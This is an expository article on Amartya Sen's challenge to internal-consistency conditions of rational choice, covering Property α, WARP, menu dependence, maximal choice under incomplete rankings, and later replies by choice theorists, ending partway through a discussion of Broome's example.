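# Amartya Sen's challenge to internal-consistency axioms of rational choice

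## Consistency conditions on choice, and Sen's argument that they cannot stand alone

Rational choice theory, a field of economics and philosophy, studies what makes the choices of a person or a group reasonable. Much of it rests on consistency conditions, rules of the form "whoever chooses this here must choose that there". Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1998, helped to work out these conditions and later attacked a common use of them in two papers in the journal *Econometrica*. In 1993 he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to achieve. In 1997 he argued that a rational chooser may act on an incomplete ranking. Sen's objections also matter in AI safety, where similar conditions underlie an argument that capable AI systems will come to behave like maximizers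 of expected utility.

### Choice functions and the conditions on them

Given a set X of options, a menu S is any non-empty subset of X that an agent might face on one occasion. A choice function C gives, for each menu S, the set C(S) of options she would choose from it. C(S) is never empty, and it may hold several options if she would be content with any of them. An internal consistency condition links C(S) for one menu to C(T) for another, without reference to anything else, such as her tastes, aims or reasons.

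The best known of these conditions is contraction consistency, or Property α, which some writers call Chernoff's condition. It requires that an agent who chooses x from a menu also choose x from any subset of that menu that contains it. In an example from Baccelli's *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013), someone who takes an apple when offered an apple, a pear and an orange also takes the apple when offered only the apple and the pear. Property α is the weakest of the classical conditions, and Baccelli finds it nearly irresistible as a norm.

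Expansion consistency, or Property γ, requires that an agent who chooses an option from each of several menus also choose it from their union. For example, someone who would choose an apple over a pear and over an orange must choose the apple when all three are available.

Property β requires that if an agent would take either of two options from one menu, then on any larger menu that includes the first, either both are acceptable to her or neither is. Suppose she is indifferent between apple and pear and between pear and orange, but prefers apple to orange. She would take either fruit from a menu of pear and orange. If an apple is added, the pear is still acceptable because she likes nothing on the menu better, but the orange is not, because she prefers the apple. Her choices violate β but satisfy α and γ.

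The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, requires that an agent who chooses x and rejects y on one occasion never choose y when x is available. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a pear at lunch would violate the axiom by taking a pear at dinner from a bowl that also holds an apple, whatever else is in the bowl.

These conditions owe their importance to a pair of theorems, which Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, restate. Let X be finite and let every non-empty subset of it count as a menu. Then α and γ hold together exactly when a single relation R, read as "at least as good as", generates every choice:

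C(S) = {x in S : x R y for every y in S}.

α and β both hold exactly when that relation is a complete ordering, meaning that it ranks every pair and is transitive (if x R y and y R z, then x R z). Together, α and β are also equivalent to WARP. Kretz and Puppe use a slightly stronger form of β, but the two forms are equivalent when α holds.

To prove this, let x R y mean that the agent chooses x, perhaps along with y, from the menu {x, y}. If she chooses x from S, then α implies that she chooses x from every pair {x, y} inside S, so x R y for every y in S. Conversely, if x R y for every y in S, she chooses x from each of those pairs. S is the union of the pairs, so by γ she chooses x from S. For transitivity, suppose x R y and y R z. If she chooses z from {x, y, z}, then α and y R z imply that y and z tie in {y, z}, so by β she also chooses y from {x, y, z}. If she chooses y, the same reasoning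 shows that she also chooses x. She therefore chooses x in every case, and α gives x R z. The same R applies to all menus, and Sen's examples challenge this feature.

Because the theorems run in both directions, the choices that satisfy the conditions are just those that a preference ordering would produce, so a theorist might drop the preference and keep the conditions. Baccelli finds this ambition in Samuelson, who wanted a theory of behaviour free of any trace of utility, and in the economist Ian Little, who in 1949 hoped to explain behaviour by reference only to behaviour. The idea is attractive because an economist can observe purchases but not utility. Historians dispute how far the ambition drove the technical work. In consumer theory, the results mainly served to establish what the hypothesis of utility maximization implies for data. They came to serve as an account of what rational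 choice is in the general theory, where the options can be anything. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate the two roles in the same way. The conditions are hypotheses that behaviour might refute, and they are also standards by which a theorist calls an agent rational or irrational, which is the use Sen objects to.

### Why two choices cannot contradict each other

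Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that the statements A and not-A contradict each other because they cannot both be true, but that acts of choice are not statements. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, reports Sen's point that choosing x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} may involve no contradiction.

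Someone who takes an apple has not asserted anything. To find a conflict between two of her acts, an observer has to turn each act into a statement, such as "x serves her purpose better than y". That requires some view of what her purpose is, and the assumption that x and y rank the same way for that purpose whatever else is on the menu.

A choice theorist could answer that "inconsistent" means only that a choice fails to fit the pattern, not that it involves a logical contradiction. Many economists do use the word this way, but they still have to explain why an agent should mind failing to fit. The natural explanation is that she ends up with something worse, by her own standards, than she could have had. That explanation relies on the goals and values that the internal approach had set aside.

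Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's paper. The negative claim is that no formal condition on choices binds every rational agent without exception. The positive claim is that such a condition binds only given some assumption about what the agent prefers. The positive claim does not entail the negative one, because some condition might hold for every agent once her preferences have determined what the options are. An argument against Sen's examples may therefore weaken the negative claim without affecting the positive one.

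Sen's challenge also extends beyond α and related conditions. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, a chapter that dates from the mid-1990s, Sen (2012) includes the strong independence axiom and the sure-thing principle, which theorists use to derive expected-utility maximization. He grants that pragmatic reasons for using such conditions remain, but denies that anyone can defend them, or even interpret them properly, without an external reference, meaning goals, values or norms from outside the choices.

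### Apples, tea and fasting

All of Sen's main examples have one form:

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

The agent chooses y from the larger menu. Since y is also on the smaller menu, α requires her to choose it there, but she chooses only x. She also violates WARP, because she chooses y and rejects x from the larger menu, then chooses x from the smaller one when y is available. The behaviour seems silly. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, hears that there is also crème caramel, and asks for the brownies.

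Now suppose y is the last apple in a fruit basket at a dinner table, and x is taking nothing. A polite guest chooses x. If the basket holds a second apple, z, she can take y without being rude. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's verdict that there is "nothing particularly 'inconsistent' in this pair of choices". In both cases the guest wants an apple if she can politely take one, and the second apple changes only whether she can.

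Baccelli develops a variant of this example that is harder to dismiss as an odd exception to an otherwise sound rule. A guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices are labelled x₀, x₁, x₂, ... from smallest to largest, he takes x₀ from {x₀, x₁} and x₁ from {x₀, x₁, x₂}, and he moves up by one each time the host adds a larger slice. He violates α repeatedly while following a simple rule.

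In Sen's second case, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. Between having tea (x) and staying at home (y), she chooses tea. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine (z), she stays at home. She has learned something about her host from the offer, though she has not changed her mind about tea. Sen calls this the "epistemic value" of a menu.

A well-known earlier example comes from the decision theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who in 1957 described a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant, a story Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell. The waiter offers steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. When the waiter returns to say that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve snails, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak. Luce and Raiffa wanted to show that a reasonable person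 may break the conditions. Sen drew the more general lesson that no one can judge the conditions without looking at the chooser's motives.

The last case is fasting. Someone who could eat well (z), eat a little and stay half hungry (x), or eat nothing (y) may choose to eat nothing, as a fast. If the good meal is taken away, he may eat the little there is, because he valued turning food down and there is now little to turn down. Baccelli observes that this violates α only if "eating nothing" counts as the same option on both menus. If one says instead that fasting becomes impossible once the good meal has gone, then y is missing from the smaller menu and α does not apply. Sen gives a cleaner example of the same kind in his 1997 paper. A reader under an authoritarian government is willing to read the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale. When the government bans the dissident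 paper, the reader reads nothing, unwilling to let the government make the choice.

The examples are not equally strong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish menu-dependent criteria from menu-dependent information. The rule against taking the last apple is a menu-dependent criterion, because nobody can state it without mentioning what else is in the basket. The quality of a steak or the character of a host can be described without a menu, and the menu only provides evidence about it. This makes the tea example weaker. Baccelli points out that it depends on the order of events. If the guest had heard about the cocaine first, she would stay at home even when later invited only for tea, and her choices would violate no consistency condition. On his view, a choice function should describe an agent who has already learned everything she can from the menus. Even if one accepts this view, the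 apple and cake examples are still counterexamples to the consistency conditions.

Baccelli tests the positive claim well by imagining that the polite guest has a twin with the same choice function and beliefs but no regard for manners. The twin cares only about eating fruit, yet he takes nothing when there is one apple and takes an apple when there are two. Only the polite guest's choices make sense, but nobody could tell the two apart from a record of what they chose.

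### Menu dependence is not framing

Psychologists have long known that people's choices shift for no good reason, and a reader may suspect that Sen is only describing the same thing more favourably. The obvious comparison is with framing effects, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. People respond differently to a medical programme when told that it will save 200 of 600 patients than when told that 400 of the 600 will die, though both descriptions give the same outcome.

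Sen distinguishes menu dependence from framing. In framing, only the description of the decision changes, so a change of choice needs justification. Adding a second apple to the basket changes the decision itself. The two also differ formally. Someone subject to framing makes different choices from the same menu, and so has no well-defined choice function. Sen's polite guest makes one choice from each menu, so her choice function is well defined, but her choices across menus violate a consistency condition that someone else expected them to meet.

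The tea example fits this category less well. Gekker reports a variation by the economist Kaushik Basu, in which the acquaintance invites the guest to tea twice and takes out a packet of cocaine while making the second invitation. The menu is tea or home both times, and she accepts once and refuses once. She seems to choose differently from the same menu, but this isn't a framing effect either, because the change comes from new information rather than new wording. The example suggests that a menu alone may not describe the situation fully enough to judge whether choices are consistent. Much of the later debate is about whether a fuller description can save the consistency conditions.

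### Arrow's theorem without internal consistency

The main formal result of the 1993 paper belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group's decisions should depend on its members' preferences. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete social ordering and also meet three mild requirements. If everyone prefers x to y, society must too. The social choice among some options must depend only on how people rank those options, and there must be no dictator. As Kretz and Puppe note, Arrow later showed that requiring a complete social ordering amounts to imposing WARP on the group's choices. So one could suspect that the impossibility comes from requiring internal consistency, and that a society could avoid it by dropping that requirement.

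The Borda rule, which awards points by rank, makes the suspicion look reasonable. Kretz and Puppe give an example with seven voters. Two rank the options x, y, z; two rank them z, x, y; and three rank them y, z, x. With two points for a first place and one for a second, y gets 8, z gets 7 and x gets 6, so the group chooses y. If z is removed, x beats y by four votes to three. This is Sen's pattern again, but here it comes from a voting rule rather than from manners. When the points are recalculated for each menu, the Borda rule respects unanimity, satisfies Arrow's independence requirement and has no dictator, but its choices are not consistent between menus.

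Sen's theorem closes this way out, at a price. Sakamoto and Tadenuma (2024), in *Independent Decisiveness, Dictatorship, and Inter-menu Consistency*, set out what it assumes. Sen drops every condition that links the group's choice from one menu to its choice from another, and with it any social ordering. He keeps the individuals' own complete and transitive preferences, and he still requires the method to work for every combination of them. He also keeps three conditions on the group's choice:

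- The group always chooses something (non-emptiness).
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group does not choose y when x is available (weak Pareto).
- The power of a subgroup to have y rejected in favour of x does not depend on how anyone ranks other options (independent decisiveness).

More exactly, the last condition concerns a subgroup whose members all prefer x to y. Suppose that, however the other people rank x against y, everyone's remaining preferences can be filled in so that the group chooses x and rejects y. Then the group must reject y whenever everyone in the subgroup prefers x to y.

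These assumptions imply that every menu of three or more options has a dictator: if this person strictly prefers one option on the menu to another, the second is not chosen. To prove this, Sen adapts the two lemmas of his earlier proof of Arrow's theorem. Weak Pareto gives the whole group the power to have y rejected in favour of x. The first lemma extends a subgroup's power over one pair of options to every pair on the menu. The second shows that any subgroup with this power and more than one member contains a smaller subgroup that also has it. Applying the second lemma repeatedly leaves a single person with this power. The result fails with only two options, because majority rule then meets all the conditions.

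The drawback is that independent decisiveness is a much stronger condition than Arrow's independence. The Borda rule satisfies Arrow's condition but violates Sen's, as the same seven voters show. Four of them prefer x to y, and by ranking z suitably they can get x chosen and y rejected however the other three vote. Yet in the example the group chooses y. Kretz and Puppe object that Sen's condition is far from Arrow's idea and restores some of the independence from context that giving up consistency was supposed to remove. Their objection has force, because a theorist who thinks that the presence of z may properly affect the choice between x and y could well think the same of people's opinions about z.

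In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) calls the result an "exactly similar impossibility" to Arrow's. Sakamoto and Tadenuma show that the similarity is not quite exact, because Sen's assumptions allow a different dictator for each menu, whereas Arrow's dictator rules over all menus. Having different dictators can be harmless. For example, a society might let its best public health expert choose among health policies and its best transport expert choose among transport policies. To prove that one person dictates on every menu of three or more options, they had to add a condition linking the group's choices across menus, and they used an extension of Chernoff's condition.

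## Sen's defence of maximizing with an incomplete ranking

In 1993 Sen argued for limits on what theorists may demand of a chooser whose aims they do not know. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that a reasonable chooser maximizes, though in a wider sense than economists usually give the word. The paper gives two reasons why the act of choosing matters to a theory of maximizing. People may care how an outcome comes about, including who does the choosing ("process significance"), and they often have to choose before they have finished judging ("decisional inescapability"). Sen thinks that maximizing can accommodate both, but that the regularities economists expect in choices will need "significant modification".

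### Outcomes that include the act of choice

A guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but when she chooses for herself, she takes a less comfortable one. An economist who records only where people sit will conclude that she prefers the less comfortable chair, and will then be puzzled that she is pleased when the host gives her the most comfortable one.

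Sen calls the final seating the culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process, such as who chose and how. The guest has an ordinary ranking of comprehensive outcomes, with being shown to the good chair first, picking a plain chair second, and rushing to the good chair last. When the host leaves the choice to her, only the last two are available, so she picks a plain chair, the better of the two.

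Sen calls it chooser dependence when a person's ranking of two results depends on who makes the choice. It often occurs together with menu dependence. For example, a polite guest who leaves the last apple may still be glad if someone else insists that she take it. Her reluctance depends on the menu, because the apple is the last one, and on the chooser, because she would be the one choosing to take it.

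The woman at the party may want a reputation for being considerate, dislike the looks she would get, think it wrong to grab the best seat, or follow custom. An economist can easily treat concern for reputation as self-interest, since she accepts an uncomfortable afternoon to get future invitations. That account does not fit someone who thinks grabbing is wrong, and Sen wants a theory of maximizing that covers her too.

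### Optimal and maximal options

The second reason, that people must sometimes choose before their ranking is complete, needs some notation. As before, x R y means that x is at least as good as y. Let x P y mean that x is strictly better, so that x R y holds and y R x does not. If neither x R y nor y R x holds, the pair is unranked. For a menu S, the optimal set B(S,R) and the maximal set M(S,R) are:

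B(S,R) = {x in S : x R y for every y in S}

M(S,R) = {x in S : there is no y in S with y P x}.

Every optimal option is maximal, because nothing can be strictly better than an option that is at least as good as everything else. But a maximal option need not be optimal. If a graduate is offered a job in Oslo and a fellowship in Nairobi, and cannot say that either is at least as good as the other, then both offers are maximal but neither is optimal.

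If the ranking is transitive, the maximal and optimal sets differ only when the optimal set is empty. Suppose x is optimal and m is maximal. Then x R m, and since m is maximal, x is not strictly better than m, so m R x. Because x is at least as good as everything on the menu, transitivity implies that m is too, so m is also optimal.

Maximal options exist under much weaker conditions than optimal ones. Every finite menu contains a maximal option exactly when strict preference has no cycles (Theorem 5.2 of the 1997 paper). The ranking need not be complete or even transitive. If there are no cycles, someone who starts from any option and keeps moving to a better one never returns to an earlier option, so on a finite menu they must eventually reach an option with none better. If there is a cycle, say x better than y, y better than z and z better than x, then the menu {x, y, z} has no maximal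 option.

### Buridan's ass and unfinished rankings

In an old philosophical story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. The donkey is usually taken to be indifferent between them. Sen finds that reading uninteresting, since both stacks are then optimal and the donkey loses nothing by taking either. He supposes instead that the donkey cannot rank them. Neither stack is then optimal, but both are maximal, because each is better than starving and neither is better than the other, so the donkey should eat one of them. Sen writes, "Only an ass will wait for optimization". Jitendranath (2024) quotes this passage in *Optimization and Beyond* in order to attack it.

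Jitendranath replies that the prospect of starving is a reason to rank the stacks as equally good. If so, an optimal option exists, and the story doesn't support Sen's argument. But the prospect of starving shows only that each stack is better than no hay. Suppose someone adds a handful of hay to the left-hand stack. A donkey that had judged the stacks exactly equal should now prefer the left one, but a donkey that could not weigh the size of one against the freshness of the other may still be unable to rank them, even though starving is as bad as before.

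In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes two reasons why a ranking may be incomplete. Incompleteness is tentative when more information or more thought could remove it. The donkey's case is probably like this, since one stack was very likely larger or tastier. Incompleteness is assertive when the chooser has finished reasoning and concludes that neither option is at least as good as the other. Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist acts: the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may conclude, with nothing about the pair left to settle, that neither saving the city nor saving the people is at least as good as the other. He can still rank other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

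Sen denies that the difficulty comes from lacking a common unit for lives and monuments. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without a common unit.

The rule of choosing a maximal option is the same in both kinds of case, and Jitendranath objects to it in both. Where more information could settle the ranking, Jitendranath argues that one should look for it. The example is a doctor who cannot rank giving a COVID-19 patient hydroxychloroquine against withholding it while the trials are still inconclusive. Sen regards the advice to look for more information as an evasion. If the patient needs a decision today, withholding the drug is also a choice, and the doctor has to make it with the ranking she has.

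For cases where no further inquiry would help, Jitendranath turns to *Sophie's Choice*. A Nazi guard tells Sophie that only one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. Neither option ranks above the other, so both are maximal, and on Sen's view she has a rationally justified choice. Jitendranath finds that implausible, and calls a choice hard when no option on the menu is rationally justified. To support the example with a formal argument, Jitendranath proposes that adding an option to a menu that is not hard should not make it hard, provided that choosing between the new option and any option the agent would take from the original menu is not hard either. Every pair contains a maximal option, so no pair is hard under Sen's rule. Any finite menu can be built from a pair by adding one option at a time, so the principle and Sen's rule together imply that no choice is ever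 hard.

How much this objection damages Sen's position depends on what "justified" means. Sen grants that we cannot determine by reasoning alone which of several maximal options to take. He can therefore accept that Sophie has no reason to name one child rather than the other, and still hold that she does not act irrationally, whichever child she names. Jitendranath needs the stronger claim that neither choice would be justified, which the horror of the case does not establish.

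### Choices from an incomplete ranking

Suppose the Oslo employer also offers a second post, identical except for a slightly higher salary. Call the original post A, the better-paid one A+ and the Nairobi fellowship B. The graduate prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. A little more money does not settle a comparison between two such different lives. The options she could reasonably choose from each menu are as follows.

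| Menu | Maximal options |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | A, B |
| {A+, A} | A+ |
| {A+, B} | A+, B |
| {A+, A, B} | A+, B |

Property β fails. Both A and B are choosable from {A, B}, so under β either both or neither should be choosable from the menu of all three, but only B is. WARP also fails, because she could choose B and reject A from the larger menu, yet A is choosable from {A, B}, where B is also available.

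Properties α and γ both follow from the definition of a maximal option. If nothing on a large menu beats B, nothing on a smaller menu drawn from it does. If nothing on either of two menus beats B, nothing on their union does. As Tyson (2005) puts the earlier theorem in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, α and γ hold together exactly when the choosable options are the maximal ones of some strict preference without cycles.

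An economist usually sees only the option a person takes, not the others she would have been content to take. The graduate might pick B when all three offers are open, but pick A over B when A+ is gone. If the economist treats those single picks as her choice function, then α fails too, in the same pattern as the polite guest's choices about the last apple. But the explanation is different, because her ranking of A and B does not vary with the menu. She picked arbitrarily each time, and never took an offer when she preferred another on the menu. This does not settle whether a trader could exploit her through a series of swaps.

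Experimenters can get closer to the choosable sets by letting people tick more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 138 subjects, who each saw 50 menus made up from six pairs of gift cards. One menu, drawn at random, determined the reward. A subject who had ticked everything on it received a random item from it. A subject who had ticked only some items chose again, and lost money if she switched to an item she had not ticked. On menus of two, subjects ticked both items about 16% of the time. For 100 of the subjects, a complete ranking that allowed ties fitted the data once Gerasimou discarded at most 15 of their 50 choices, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. These results show that choosable sets often have more than one member, but not whether this is because subjects are indifferent or because they cannot compare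 the items. Gerasimou tested only complete rankings, and ticking both items on a menu of two is consistent with either explanation.

### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

A critic might say that maximal choice is only optimizing under another name, and this objection has some formal basis. Let x R+ y mean that y is not strictly better than x under R. The new relation R+ turns every unranked pair into a tie and leaves all other comparisons unchanged. An option is then at least as good as everything on a menu under R+ exactly when nothing on the menu is strictly better than it under R. So on every menu, the maximal options under R are the optimal options under R+ (Theorem 5.4).

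The reverse does not hold, because by Theorem 5.5 some patterns of optimal choice are not the maximal choices of any relation. Suppose someone finds z exactly as good as x and exactly as good as y, but cannot rank x against y. She has no optimal option in {x, y}, whereas a pair always has at least one maximal option. Even if {x, y} is never a menu, no relation can reproduce her optimal choices as maximal ones. Only z is optimal in {x, y, z}, so the relation would have to rank something strictly above x and something strictly above y. It could not rank z above either, because both options are optimal in {x, z} and in {y, z}. It would therefore have to rank x and y strictly above each other, which is impossible. If every set of options is a menu and contains an optimal option, the relation must be complete, and the optimal and maximal options are then the same.

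Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Maximal-Element Rationalizability*, use the same construction for any collection of menus, provided the agent always chooses something. They find that completeness alone has no observable consequences, because whenever the observed choices are the maximal options of some relation, they are also the maximal options of a complete one. Completeness does have consequences when the relation must also be transitive. In their example, which has the structure of the graduate's pairwise choices, a transitive but incomplete ranking produces the choices, but no complete and transitive ranking can.

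This helps to explain why Sen treats R+ as a device and not as the agent's preference. Calling A and B tied means that each is at least as good as the other, and the graduate denies both claims. If she judged them equal and her ranking were transitive, the extra salary would make her prefer A+ to B, but it does not. Under R+ she is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, yet prefers A+ to A. Treating R+ as her real preference therefore replaces her incomplete but transitive ranking with a complete one that is not transitive.

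Her choices alone cannot prove that this is a mistake, because the person in the earlier fruit example, whose indifference is not transitive, makes choices of the same form. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by behaviour, and they base a theory of choice on an axiom weaker than WARP. But the observer has to assume something about indifference, most naturally that it is transitive. Without such an assumption, only the chooser's own account of her reasons could show whether she is indifferent or undecided. This fits Sen's view that choices need an external reference.

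### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued from the 1950s onwards that people lack the information and computing power to optimize. In his view they satisfice, settling for an option that meets some standard without establishing that it is the best. Sen reads this as a form of maximizing. For example, a woman selling her house may receive offers that differ in price, date and conditions. If she sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking the acceptable ones against each other, every acceptable offer is maximal, and she can take any of them.

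Sen's reading suits a satisficer whose standard stays fixed, but Tyson models one whose standard changes. This agent has preferences among all the options but notices fewer of those preferences when the menu is more complicated. In Tyson's example, four options have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Faced with all four, the agent notices only that the worst is worse than the others, and would accept any of the top three. Removing the worst option makes the menu simpler, and the agent then notices that the best option beats the other two and accepts only that one. The option with utility 1 is therefore choosable from the large menu but not from the small one, which violates α. Under maximal choice from a fixed ranking, an option that is choosable from a large menu is also choosable from any smaller menu that contains it, so Sen's reading covers only part of what Simon's idea allows.

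### Self-imposed constraints

Some people hold back from the option they would like best, and Sen represents them as choosing in two steps. The agent first selects from the menu S a set K(S) of options that she regards as permissible, and then she takes a maximal option from K(S). For example, suppose a guest likes big slices of cake but follows the rule of taking the second-largest. Her K(S) is every slice except the largest, and she takes the largest slice in K(S).

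For any single menu, a theorist can replace the constraint with a preference whose maximal options are the ones the constrained agent would choose (Theorem 6.1). One such preference ranks every permissible option above every forbidden one and keeps the original ranking of the permissible options. For the guest, this means treating the biggest slice as the one she likes least.

Theorem 6.2 states that there may be no single preference that works for all menus. Offered a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one, so the imitating preference must rank small above medium. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one, so nothing on that menu can rank above medium, yet the small slice is still on it. A single ranking can still work if an agent refuses the same options on every menu that offers an alternative, because a theorist can put those options at the bottom. The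 imitation fails when what is permissible depends on what else is available, as with many rules of manners and fairness.

Even where a single preference reproduces the choices, Sen thinks it misdescribes someone who acts from duty. The constraint limits how she pursues her goals and need not be one of them. The guest passes over the biggest slice to follow a rule, and a theory that attributes her choice to a taste for small slices leaves that rule out. The theory also fails when the rule no longer applies. It implies that she will be disappointed if the host puts the biggest slice on her plate, but she is as pleased as the woman whose host shows her to the best chair in the garden.

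## How choice theorists replied

Choice theorists mostly accepted that Sen's polite guest behaves sensibly. Their typical reply, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe it, was to reformulate the model so that her choices no longer violated the consistency conditions. This defends the conditions only if an agent can still violate them, and it answers Sen only if theorists can reformulate the model without asking what the chooser is trying to achieve.

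### Adding the norm to the model

Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, formalized the guest's manners as a rule of choice. The agent ranks the options on the menu and, if one ranks above all the others, takes the next best. If several tie for the top, she may take any of them. In Sen's fruit basket, suppose she likes two apples equally and prefers either to nothing. She takes nothing when only one apple is left, because it is her unique favourite, but takes an apple when both are there, because they tie. Baigent and Gaertner also found conditions on a choice function that hold exactly when an agent follows this rule, so an observer could test for it.

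Bossert and Suzumura raise two objections. The first is that the informal version of the rule allows the agent to take either of two tied options, whereas the formal version puts both in her choice set. This seems minor, because a choice set with two members usually just means that she would be content with either. The more serious objection is that the rule uses the agent's own taste to determine what other people want. That works for slices of cake, where everyone presumably wants the biggest, but not for mixed fruit. Suppose the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. Under the rule she takes the orange, but if everyone else at the table prefers oranges, that is no more polite than taking the apple.

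Bossert and Suzumura's own model can represent any norm that forbids particular choices. A norm N is a list of pairs (S, w), each meaning that the agent may not take option w from menu S. Let A(S) be the set of options in S that the norm permits, and assume that it always permits at least one. An agent's choices are rationalizable given N if there is a relation R such that, for every menu S,

C(S) = {x in A(S) : x R y for every y in A(S)}.

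A chosen option therefore has to be at least as good as the other permitted options, but it need not be as good as the forbidden ones. Sen's self-imposed constraints work much the same way.

As before, let x be taking nothing, y an apple and z a second apple. The norm against taking the last apple has one entry, ({x, y}, y), so A({x, y}) = {x} and the guest takes nothing, however much she would like the apple. The norm forbids nothing on the larger menu, so A({x, y, z}) = {x, y, z}, and she takes y if she ranks it highest. A single ranking with y at the top explains both choices. If the list is empty, the model reduces to the ordinary theory.

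An agent can still fail the test once the norm is fixed. Say that her choices reveal x to be at least as good as y if she ever chooses x from a menu on which the norm permits y. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a suitable R exists exactly when she meets this condition: if her choices reveal a permitted option to be at least as good as every permitted option on a menu, then she is willing to choose it from that menu. Leaving the last apple reveals nothing about her taste for apples, because the norm rules it out. But suppose she will take only a pear when the basket holds two apples and two pears, and only an apple when someone adds a plum. She fails the test, since the norm permits apples and pears in both cases.

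Bossert and Suzumura do not restrict where the norm comes from. A two-line derivation, not in their paper, shows why this matters. Let C be any choice function.

1. Let N forbid, on each menu, every option that the agent does not choose. Then A(S) = C(S).
2. Let R rank all options as equal. Then every option in A(S) is at least as good as every other, and the formula gives back C(S).

So if a theorist may pick the norm after seeing the choices, every choice function passes, even that of the diner who switches from apple pie to brownies on hearing about the crème caramel. His choices fit a norm against ordering brownies when there is no crème caramel and against ordering pie when there is, though nobody believes in such a norm. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, studies the set of all norms that would make a given choice function rational,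 and characterizes the cases in which there is only one. The derivation implies that there is always at least one. When several norms fit, a theorist needs another source, such as a book of etiquette or the agent herself, to find out which one the agent follows.

Even a theorist who knows the norm may go wrong, because people sometimes break norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. He may take the last mango at a party, although he would never take the last pear. Bossert and Suzumura's model excludes this behavior because it assumes that agents never do what the norm forbids.

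Some menu-dependent concerns are not prohibitions. In another example from Luce and Raiffa, an arbitrator proposes a settlement after considering how far each of two parties would fall short of the most it could have got. If the agreements one party likes best are no longer available, the original settlement no longer disappoints that party, so the arbitrator moves to one that divides the disappointment between both. This violates α, but it would be artificial to say that a norm forbids the original settlement.

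### Redescribing the options

A more direct reply is that Sen has described the options badly. On this view, a guest who leaves the last apple turns down an apple that would make them look greedy. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, make this argument about a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, and about diners who order the second-cheapest wine because they suspect the cheapest is undrinkable. If the description of the options includes perceived greediness or the quality of the wine, both choices are rational in the ordinary sense. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that a model needs correcting if it leaves out the agent's motives.

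Their own method uses only the choices, and it shows what a theorist loses by not knowing the motives. It explains behaviour by several orderings, with one of them applied to each menu. Enough orderings can explain any choice function, so the method looks for the smallest number that will do. It needs ten to explain someone who always takes the second-largest of up to 1,000 slices, and those ten orderings are a poor guide to the simple motive behind the rule.

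The simplest way to redescribe the options is to include the whole menu in each option's description. "An apple from a basket with one apple" and "an apple from a basket with two" then become different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no agent can violate any of the classical conditions under this redescription. Each option appears on only one menu, so no two menus overlap, and α and WARP rule nothing out. Baccelli reports that Sen thought it generally useless to define options by the chooser's intentions when the conditions link different menus. If the redescription goes this far, Sen is plainly right, because a condition that nobody can violate cannot distinguish rational choices from irrational ones.

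Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose to distinguish menus only where the agent does. A theorist treats taking x from menu A and taking x from menu B as different options if they differ in any feature relevant to the agent's criteria, and as the same option otherwise. The theorist then rewrites the menus and the choice function in these terms and applies the usual consistency conditions.

In the apple case, the guest cares whether she is taking the last apple, but not whether she leaves one behind or six, so her options include two kinds of apple, "the last apple" and "an apple with others left". She ranks the second kind above taking nothing, and taking nothing above the last apple. Described this way, her choices satisfy α. They would still violate it if she took an apple when there were two but nothing when there were three, because both baskets offer an apple with others left.

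At one extreme, the theorist treats an apple as the same option on every menu, which gives the standard theory. At the other, an apple from each menu counts as a different option, and the theory is empty because every choice function passes. Between these extremes, redescription can remove violations of α, and it never creates violations of α or WARP. A theorist who wants to find people rational will therefore be tempted to keep adding distinctions. The formal framework does not limit how many to add, because it takes the agent's distinctions as given.

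### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome tried to supply a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, whose preferences are circular: he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the defence that Maurice might offer. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could go to Rome, so for him staying at home is a different outcome in each case. He can then rank four outcomes without a circle, from best to worst: staying at home instead of going to Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

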